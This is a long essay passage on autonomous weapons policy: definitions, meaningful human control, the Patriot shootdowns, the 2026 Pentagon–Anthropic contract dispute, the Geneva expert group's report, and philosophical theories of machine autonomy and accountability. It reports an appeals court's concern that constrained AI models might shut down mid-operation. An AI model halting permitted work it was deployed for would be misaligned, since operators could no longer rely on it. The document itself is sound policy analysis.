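Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve definitions that states and international organisations had endorsed or used in official documents between 2012 and 2020. They found that the four most common aspects were autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of deploying the weapon. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning.

The twelve definitions differ in kind. NATO's defines autonomous systems in general, and Israel's is mostly an argument that humans always make the decisions and that weapons never "decide" anything. Comparing them still shows that autonomy is often confused with the absence of control. A machine can do a task without help while people keep the power to stop it, as the crew of a Phalanx does. The 2017 Dutch definition combined the two ideas, covering only weapons that select and engage targets without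 human intervention and that people deploy knowing nobody can stop the attack after launch. It therefore excluded the Phalanx and probably included the Harpy.

Taddeo and Blanchard propose defining an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. People deploy it to exert physical force on an object or a person, and it can "identify, select or attack" the target without such intervention. It may also be able to adapt, by which they mean changing the rules that govern how its states change. The definition covers weapons operated with or without human control.

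The word "or" makes this definition very broad. It seems to cover even a heat-seeking missile that a pilot has fired at a chosen aircraft. American policy would classify that missile as semi-autonomous, and paragraph 25 would exclude it.

The boundary between autonomous and merely automatic weapons is less sharp than Taddeo and Blanchard suggest. They exclude land mines because a mine only reacts to a trigger. But some mines contain a timer that disarms them after a set period, so they change their own state without anyone intervening. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that a mine pursues no goal. The distinction would then depend entirely on what counts as a goal, and people can describe almost any machine as having one.

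They also criticise the American and ICRC definitions for ignoring adaptation, but their own definition makes adaptation optional, so deleting that clause would not change which weapons it covers. Legislators could still use the clause as a reminder to write extra duties for weapons that learn.

Taddeo and Blanchard call their definition value-neutral, and it does avoid judging which weapons are acceptable. A legislature that used it to decide which weapons a rule covers would still be making a political choice, because the rule would then cover ordinary guided missiles.

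### "Fully autonomous" in a contract

In 2026 the line between full and partial autonomy became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

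On 26 February its chief executive refused the Pentagon's final demand. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" by choosing and attacking targets themselves. He wrote that they might prove critical for national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He supported partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine". That example is awkward because Russia's V2U is also used there.

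Amodei's category is probably narrower than the American one, because it arguably leaves out supervised weapons such as the Phalanx in automatic mode. But it is much wider than China's. The California court recorded that a Claude model does not change after deployment, so a drone that used Claude to choose and attack people would lack evolution, one of the five features in China's definition. A ban that required all five would not cover the drone, but Anthropic's would.

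Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The word "lawful" also sets a scope test, but its scope depends on what the law prohibits. According to War on the Rocks, Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Using Claude in a weapon that passed the required reviews and complied with the law of war could therefore be allowed under the Pentagon's wording but forbidden under Anthropic's.

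NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says instead that the directive requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's reading fits the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon much better.

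Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) traces the dispute to different definitions of "responsible AI". The two sides also disagreed about who may set the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, while Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic could do little to enforce its definition. The California court found that Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut down a deployed model. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic would have been a poor forum, because it could not learn enough about the Pentagon's conduct to question it.

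Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon two days after Amodei's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons among the company's forbidden uses. The contract clause is weaker because it bars the military from using the models to independently direct such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the directive requires human judgment rather than control, that condition may rarely apply.

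OpenAI replies that its protection does not depend on that clause alone. Its models run only in the cloud, under its own safety software and with its staff involved, and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This is a good argument about a drone cut off by jamming, but it is less convincing about the targeting program in the previous section, which could run in a data centre and send coordinates to a missile.

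On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticism and denied it due process.

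On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the request still appeared to be pending in late November. Both rulings concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither seems to have depended on the definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

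## What meaningful human control requires

Britain, China and France tried to identify objectionable weapons by what the machine can do. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the campaign group Article 36 instead asked what people must do. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to that paper.

Article 36 later explained the phrase "meaningful human control" with two premises. The first is that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control over the attack. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude this second case.

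The phrase "meaningful human control" had become a major theme of the Geneva talks by May 2014. Governments could endorse it without first agreeing on what autonomy or control was. Horowitz and Scharre warned that, at best, it moved the argument to the meaning of "meaningful". The phrase remains in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

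### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The battery's computer classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew's equipment sent the jet an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

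A British board of inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor. It meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets.

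On 2 April another Patriot's radar produced a false missile track, and the system shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

The Tornado's case is the more troubling of the two for rule-makers. The battery's crew would have satisfied a law that merely required a human to approve each attack, because they saw the track and chose to fire. They had the authority to refuse but no information that gave them a reason to. Blaming them would be harsh, and the people who set the classification criteria, designed the training and put the battery into service without its communications have more to explain.

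### Four accounts of control

Horowitz and Scharre worked from the way armed forces already use weapons. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the military has trained its operators properly

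Horowitz and Scharre's benchmark is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile, yet Horowitz and Scharre hold that the pilot has meaningful control. Control in their sense therefore does not require seeing the target or steering the weapon. The Tornado's attackers made a conscious decision but lacked adequate information and training.

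The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from a theory of free will in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and are their own. Their first condition, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their second, **tracing**, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

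Tracking depends on how the system would have behaved if the facts had been different. A weapon that destroys a tank tracks its commander's reasons only if it would not have fired if the crew had been surrendering. "The system" includes people and procedures as well as the machine, so a crude weapon can satisfy the condition if its users confine it to places where nobody could surrender to it. Tracking also does not require anyone to watch the weapon constantly. The condition is hard to apply because it depends on which reasons count as "relevant", and a terrorist's drone may respond perfectly to the terrorist's reasons. To exclude that case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need to appeal to moral reasons, which an inspector cannot identify by examining a machine.

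The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini (2019) doubt that one standard of human control can suit every weapon. They propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine how much control the law requires. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, a human has only a limited time to veto the program's selection. At the fifth, the program attacks without further human involvement.

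They would require the higher levels of human control by default and allow exceptions only where states had agreed on them for particular weapons and uses. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets is an obvious candidate for an exception. An inspector can check a weapon's level far more easily than its responsiveness to reasons. But the Tornado's attackers were at the third level, where a human must approve, so the level is a poor measure of control unless the rule also specifies what the approver must know.

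American policy uses the word "judgment" and avoids "control". Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because no fixed level suited every situation. It also distinguished judgment over the use of force from manual control of a weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to launch. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator.

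Human judgement and human control are better understood as separate requirements, because a commander may judge carefully whether to launch a weapon that nobody can influence afterwards. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) nevertheless lists "appropriate levels of human judgement" beside "significant" and "effective" control, as if all three were points on one scale.

### One strike, four verdicts

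Suppose an army launches a radar-hunting Harpy drone over a valley where its intelligence officers have located two air-defence radars. The enemy then moves one of the radars into a hospital courtyard. Ninety minutes after launch, the drone detects that radar's signal and attacks, and the explosion kills patients.

On Horowitz and Scharre's account, the verdict depends on what the crew knew at launch. Their decision was probably informed enough if such radars rarely move and the crew had checked the valley for places where civilians gather, but it was not informed enough if the enemy was known to move its radars every hour.

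The strike fails the tracking condition. Any decent commander would have called it off because of the hospital, but neither the drone nor the limits on its flight responded to that reason. The same drone might have met the condition if it had searched for only ten minutes, or over empty desert. The tracing condition may still hold if the officer who approved the launch understood that the drone recognises signals, not hospitals, and knew who would answer for the result.

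Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rules out the strike regardless of the hospital, because the Harpy works at their fifth level and an attack over an inhabited valley is unlikely to qualify for an exception. The American standard probably permits it, since a commander judged when, where and how to use the drone, and the drone stayed within the intended time and area. The commander would still have to follow the law of war, including the duty to take precautions.

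The choice of account changes where an investigator looks. Horowitz and Scharre's test leads to the crew's intelligence file, tracking leads to whoever set the search limits, and graded levels lead to the government that allowed this use. The American standard leads to the commander and the officials who approved the weapon. Tracking comes closest to identifying what went wrong in the valley, but a legal test based on it would need terms an inspector can measure, such as minutes and square kilometres.

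### Control spread through the targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that participants in this debate often look for control in the wrong place, because an organisation controls an air attack through many people, most of whom have finished their work before the aircraft takes off. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes how modern air forces plan attacks. Commanders set objectives, analysts study possible targets, lawyers and planners estimate the damage, and a commander approves the strike. The pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb may be above cloud, unable to see the target, and using coordinates that others supplied. Anyone who examined only the pilot might therefore conclude that nobody controlled the bomb.

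At the final Geneva session, British diplomats similarly warned that focusing narrowly on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life would miss other forms of governance and control, according to a United Nations transcript. Canada also said that control could be direct or indirect, and could come before or during an attack.

Ekelhof is right about the pilot, but the example does not carry over easily to an autonomous weapon. A person involved in planning the satellite-guided bomb strike chose that particular building, whereas the people behind the Harpy's strike chose only a valley and a type of signal. None of them chose the radar in the courtyard, and adding more planners would not change that.

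In the same debate, Bangladesh similarly worried that indirect control could leave human involvement "merely remote or procedural". It wanted judgment to remain meaningful in the circumstances where force is applied. Distributing control among several people can also make accountability harder. If an analyst, a lawyer, a programmer and a commander each understand only part of the operation, nobody may meet the tracing condition. A sensible rule could accept Ekelhof's description and still require one named person to understand how the parts fit together.

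### When the definition already contains the rule

Campaigners have often described the weapons they oppose as ones that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch used that description for years. In the final Geneva session, Panama similarly described the group's original purpose as regulating weapons that would operate without human control.

On this definition, a weapon under meaningful human control cannot be autonomous. Requiring such control is therefore the same rule as banning autonomous weapons, although the requirement sounds like a compromise and the ban sounds like a hard line.

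This circularity helps a government that wants to avoid scrutiny, because it can shift the argument from whether it has met its duty to whether it has that duty at all. If asked about its Harpy drones, it can answer that a commander controls every launch, so the drones are not autonomous and the rule does not apply to them.

A functional definition separates the question of whether a weapon is autonomous from the question of whether humans have adequate control over it. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, the definition covers the Harpy from the start, and its owner has to show adequate control. Some autonomous weapons could meet that requirement. The ICRC, Britain and Canada argue this way, and American policy takes the same approach but requires human judgment instead of control. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report also uses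 a functional definition. The 2022 proposal by France, Germany and their partners mixed this definition with one that combines the two questions.

Campaigners have also moved towards the functional reading. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the Geneva draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations, a combination that makes sense only if some autonomous weapons can lawfully remain in use.

Many supporters of a ban held a third view, which is easy to confuse with the circular one. Horowitz and Scharre report that these supporters wanted to require meaningful human control for all weapons, and believed that autonomous weapons were unlikely to meet that requirement. This belief is a prediction, so evidence can count against it. A Phalanx that fires only at fast incoming missiles, under a trained crew who chose when to switch it on, seems a fairly good counterexample.

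The functional definition keeps the questions separate only if control can consist of something other than intervention during the attack. Singapore made this point in Geneva when it objected to a proposal that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a system's operation. It said the proposal seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy and be impossible for air defences that have seconds to respond. The ICRC gave the most useful answer, which was that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can do so in advance by limiting where the weapon searches and for how long.

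### The control provisions of the Geneva report

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems provisionally agreed in December 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States "should ensure" it through several measures. A responsible chain of command had to include a human assessment of legal obligations. Those responsible for using the weapon had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the scale of the operation. People also had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it had to have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise it.

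Delegations changed a good deal of this before they adopted the report.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that its use must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Scale of an operation | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements missing from the text debated at the final session |
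| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Restriction gone by July 2026 |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | "Material" as the test of significance |
| Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | No manufacture, acquisition or transfer, with narrow exceptions | Paragraph removed on 3 September |

Delegations disagreed over a seemingly minor change to the word order in the standard. Israel explained that presenting "human judgment and control" as a single concept led people to read it as ongoing human control over the system. With "human" attached only to "judgment", control can include software limits and procedures. Britain supported the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and Greece accepted the new order because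 the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the group had already said states should limit targets, duration and area. In the 2026 debate, the ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, and argued that all of them were therefore a minimum. Canada replied, in effect, that they were neither existing obligations nor cumulative. On the ICRC's view, an army that launches a Harpy must limit the weapon's search, while on Canada's it may rely on another measure that suits the context.

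The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because delegations could not agree on whether it should use "shall" or "should". According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal.

#### Responsibility

The December draft states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", which the CCW's members had endorsed in similar words in 2019. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons throughout the weapons' life cycle. States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. According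 to a United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting the adopted report a few days later that it included measures on responsibility and accountability.

The principle prevents an army from blaming the drone but does not identify the person who should answer instead. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, and the Tornado's case supports this. The December draft creates what Bovens calls a forum, but it is an internal one, so the armed forces could end up judging themselves.

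Most of the December measures would have done little to protect the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot battery already belonged to a chain of command, defended a limited area and had an off switch. The provisions that address what went wrong are less prominent, but they deserve at least as much attention as the chain of command. Under them, states *should* provide understandable interfaces, train people in the system's limitations, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough scrutiny.

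#### Türkiye's reading and the ICRC's additions

Before the adoption, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. It also read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. It took the word "must" in the text to reflect only the obligations that each state already has.

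The part about constant control is hardly controversial, since the ICRC says much the same. The ICRC and Türkiye also agree that the duty is not new. The ICRC concludes that the measures are mandatory, because existing law already obliges every user to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, while Türkiye concludes that the text adds nothing to what a state has already accepted. Russia goes further and wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, which would leave other governments with little basis for calling any particular form inadequate.

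In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed adding its ban on targeting people as paragraph 35 *bis*. The ban covers weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording echoes the treaty ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it feared that police forces would adopt them.

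The other addition, 36(b) *bis*, would restore the restriction on targets by limiting them to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a journey. An autonomous weapon might correctly identify the bus as a military target but strike it after the soldiers have returned it, whereas a tank would not become a civilian object in that time. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions neither addition. A shorter search might have saved the patients in the valley, but this restriction would not have, because a military radar in a hospital courtyard is still a military objective by nature.

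## Autonomy as self-government and as agency

The Geneva negotiators ruled out transferring responsibility to machines as a matter of principle. That principle rests partly on a view of what machines are like. Many philosophers would say that a drone cannot bear responsibility because it does not govern itself, and self-government is the oldest and most demanding meaning of "autonomy". Computer scientists and some philosophers of information have since defined autonomy and agency in ways that require far less, and at least one of those definitions has led its supporters to call machines accountable.

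### Governing oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates two kinds of self-government. Moral autonomy is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy is a trait people can show in any part of their lives, such as choosing a career.

The idea of autonomy as self-government comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that an autonomous will is a law to itself. In one of his examples, a man needs a loan and considers promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. The man asks what would happen if everyone in need made such promises. Nobody would believe them, so the principle defeats itself and he has to reject it. He governs himself if he rejects it because his own reason shows that it fails, but something outside his reason governs him if he stays honest only because he fears a court. Kant thought every rational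 being would arrive at the same law, so he did not mean that people may pick whatever rules they like.

To be autonomous in Kant's sense, a machine would therefore need to do more than obey a moral rule. A lending program that never makes a false statement because engineers blocked such statements is like the man who fears the court. The program would have to test a principle by reasoning and act on the result because the reasoning was good, even where its training pushed the other way. It would also have to be free, and it is hard to say what evidence could show that.

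Harry Frankfurt offered a less lofty account in 1971, based on desires about desires. Two addicts crave a drug and take it. One wishes the craving would not move him to act, while the other is content to be moved by it. Only the first acts against his own will. Frankfurt thought that a creature with no such higher-order wishes, which follows whichever desire is strongest, is not a person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, Frankfurt was describing freedom of the will, but other philosophers took up his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory and revised it in 1988 so that autonomy no longer requires people to identify with their desires, only to be able to ask whether they do.

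On Frankfurt's view, a machine would need at least two layers of attitudes, and the upper layer would have to affect which of the lower-layer attitudes the machine acted on. Some very simple programs nearly fit this description. A delivery robot might have the goal of arriving quickly and a rule that suspends this goal near a school. The rule is about a goal, but it seems wrong to say that the robot *wants* to be the kind of robot that slows down. It is difficult to explain why without appealing to consciousness. Dworkin's version would also require the robot to question the rule, and presumably to be able to change it.

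Critics call these theories hierarchical, and Whittingham objects that they give a privileged part of the self control over the rest. Manipulation is a more serious problem when the theories are applied to machines. If a hypnotist implants both a desire and the wish to act on it, the victim passes Frankfurt's test but hardly governs himself. Developers are in the hypnotist's position, because they train both a model's behaviour and its statements about that behaviour. A defender can answer that parents and schools also shape what children later endorse. The difference would then lie in how far people can later revise what their upbringing instilled, which makes Dworkin's condition more useful than Frankfurt's.

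People usually connect self-government with accountability because the actor in Bovens's relationship has to justify their conduct, and only someone who weighed reasons has any of their own to offer. The actor is also supposed to be able to accept the forum's judgement and behave differently. The cook who served spoiled fish could have noticed the temptation to get through the evening's orders, disliked it and thrown the fish away. This is a large part of why blame fits, though an actor can be liable without any of these capacities.

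### Learning, living and changing state

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines a system as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it has perceived and learned. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to reappear, and goes there first, has more autonomy than one that follows a fixed route.

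This definition reverses some familiar classifications. The Phalanx has very little autonomy even in automatic mode, because engineers wrote its criteria for what counts as a threat. An email filter that learns which messages its user deletes has a good deal of autonomy, although the worst it can do is lose a wanted message. The definition also applies whether or not anyone supervises the system, so a system's degree of autonomy does not show how much control people have over it.

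Russell and Norvig apply the word "agent" to almost anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Most philosophers use it more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception ties agency to intentional action, and the standard theory explains intentional action by the mental states that cause it. The entry adds that some beings seem to be genuine agents even though they can't act intentionally.

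In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say that a minimal agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, must be the source of its activity in them, and must regulate that activity according to norms. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that keeps adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings and thereby helps to keep itself in existence. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies, because how well it swims affects whether it survives. They think even protocells, very simple forerunners of cells, can qualify, and they do not restrict agency to living things. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a continuous development from such protocells to human autonomy.

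Almost every existing machine fails this test. If the Phalanx misses a missile, its own parts are unaffected unless the missile hits the ship. A robot vacuum cleaner helps keep itself running by returning to its charger, but the norm that a low battery is bad comes from its manufacturer, and the robot does not build or repair its own parts. The definition therefore includes a microbe but excludes a drone that chooses its own targets. That is reasonable in a theory of life and mind, where the question is how purposes arise in nature, but it would be useless in a weapons treaty.

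### The matchbox machine

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes a definition that machines can meet much more easily. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. The autonomy condition alone is easy to meet. *The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) counts a swinging pendulum as autonomous if one watches it through a video camera for 30 seconds.

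The camera must be mentioned because Floridi and Sanders hold that nothing is an agent in itself, only at a "level of abstraction". Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define this as a finite, non-empty set of observables, which are features with a stated range of possible values. For example, a wine taster records colour, acidity and fruit, while a buyer records the maker, the vintage and the price. Neither is wrong about the wine, but only the buyer has the information to judge whether it is affordable.

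Floridi demonstrates the method with a machine that Donald Michie designed in 1961 to play noughts and crosses. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position the machine may face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. To move, an operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If the machine loses the game, the operator removes the bead played from each box used. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

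Suppose the first box contains four beads for each of the three possible opening moves (the corner, the edge and the centre). The machine then opens in the corner with a probability of 4/12, or 33 per cent. If it opens there and wins, the box holds seven corner beads out of fifteen, and the probability rises to 47 per cent. If it opens there and loses, the box holds three corner beads out of eleven, and the probability falls to 27 per cent. After enough games with these adjustments, the machine stops losing.

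| | Someone watches a series of games | Someone also sees the boxes and the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Yes, it answers each move | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, its choices do not follow from the opponent's moves alone | Yes |
| Adaptable | Yes, its way of choosing improves | No, it follows one fixed procedure |
| Agent | Yes | No |

The change in the third row depends on what counts as a rule. An observer who sees only the games finds that the machine used to open in the corner a third of the time and now does so about half the time, so its rule for choosing seems to have changed. An observer who can see inside the boxes knows that the rule was always to draw a bead at random and update the boxes afterwards. Only the number of beads has changed, and the beads are part of the machine's state. For the second observer, the machine therefore doesn't count as an agent, although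 it is the same machine in both cases.

Floridi and Sanders accept that a learning program is an agent to a customer who cannot read its code but not to someone who can. A company could therefore end its product's agency by publishing the code. Floridi replies that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, so they have to justify the purpose. This is a fair answer in philosophy, but a legislator would also have to specify in the statute which view counts. Otherwise, two investigators of the same accident, one with access to the code and one without, would classify the machine differently.

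### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi uses this definition to argue that a machine can be morally accountable even though nobody could sensibly blame it. The argument has five premises:

1. An action is open to moral assessment if it can cause good or evil.
2. An agent that can perform such actions is a moral agent.
3. Some machines are agents that can perform them.
4. A moral agent is accountable for the good or evil of which it is the source.
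5. Moral responsibility, which makes praise or blame fitting, also requires the right intentional states, and these machines lack them.

Floridi supports the third premise with the example of a hospital in which two carers, H and W, monitor patients, make their own decisions and revise their methods based on earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is software, but an observer who sees only what they do cannot tell which is which. Floridi argues that if the human's act was a moral action, the software's was too.

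The argument depends mainly on the second and fourth premises, which Floridi defends with cases where the source of an outcome deserves neither praise nor blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, but the dog was only playing a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after trying hard to avoid both. Floridi holds that Oedipus was accountable for the evil but not responsible for it.

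Floridi's sense of "accountable", unlike Bovens's, requires no forum, no explanation and no judgement that the agent could answer. In this sense, even the bus passenger from the first section is accountable for the strangers' marriage. If every premise is true, the argument still establishes only that a machine can be the origin of a harm and the right thing to correct.

Floridi's sanctions fit this reading: monitoring and modifying the machine, disconnecting it, and deleting it without a backup. Floridi concedes that re-engineering a harmful program no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river, but claims a practical advantage, which is that investigators can correct the program without finding a guilty individual. Large teams write software from bought-in components and revise it for years, so investigators who insist on finding a culprit may pick somebody unfairly.

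#### Johnson's objection

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, attacks the second premise by asking what an action is. On the traditional account, an agent has internal mental states, including an intention to act. These states cause outward behavior, which has an effect on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that computers meet every condition except the mental states, and argues that the crucial thing they lack is the intention to act. For example, John and Jack may have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her, but only John forms the intention and shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom.

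One reply is that some programs are also unpredictable, so they might be free in the same way. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether a computer's indeterminacy resembles a human's in the respect that matters morally. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not establish Johnson's conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. Floridi would add that we cannot inspect other people's mental states either, so demanding hidden mental states would count against people too. Neuroscientists might also one day trace human behaviour to outside causes, which would disqualify humans as agents if such tracing were enough to disqualify computers.

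Johnson's other, stronger argument is that questions of moral agency should not be settled at a level of abstraction that leaves out a machine's designer and user. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, it acts without anyone's help, but its designer made it to explode under pressure and a soldier chose the field. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. It learns as someone programmed it to learn, and if its designer and user cannot predict what it will do, they have taken a risk. The machine is not morally neutral, since its design makes some harms easier, and an assessment should cover the designer, the machine and the user together.

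Floridi could accept most of this, because he has said that a machine's accountability does not relieve its creator of responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue for the designer's responsibility. A user may see a machine that adapts, but a designer sees how it adapts. It argues that the designer therefore keeps strong moral responsibility, even for a program that can rewrite itself. This seems right as long as the designer could have foreseen the kind of harm, if not the exact event.

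#### Whether agency needs consciousness

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma defines agents more strictly than Floridi does. An agent must perform acts, so a tree growing leaves does not qualify. Dogs are agents, but only people are rational agents, because only people deliberate about reasons. Himma argues that the conditions for *moral* agency, such as free choice and an understanding of right and wrong, all presuppose consciousness, so an artificial moral agent would have to be conscious. On this view, the software in Floridi's hospital is not a moral agent unless it is conscious, however well it imitates a doctor.

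Semler (2025) disputes this, arguing that the core capacities for moral agency can exist without consciousness. People who make consciousness a condition mean different things by it. Some require awareness of the morally relevant features of a situation, while others require conscious control over the action. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian before consciously noticing them creates some difficulty for both views, although a defender can point to the driver's conscious life before and after. The case shows at most that a moral agent need not be conscious of every act, and it is weaker evidence that something never conscious of anything could be a moral agent.

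Behdadi and Munthe think this debate is stuck between the standard view, based on inner states, and a functionalist view, based on what a system can do. They suggest asking instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume a responsible participant. Legislators can make more progress with that question, because they can decide whether a program must keep a record of its reasons without first deciding whether it is conscious.

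### Whether language models qualify

Language models revived the argument because, unlike simpler machines, they can discuss their own conduct. An AI agent in the current sense is usually a language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly to pursue a goal over many steps by sending emails, running commands or editing files.

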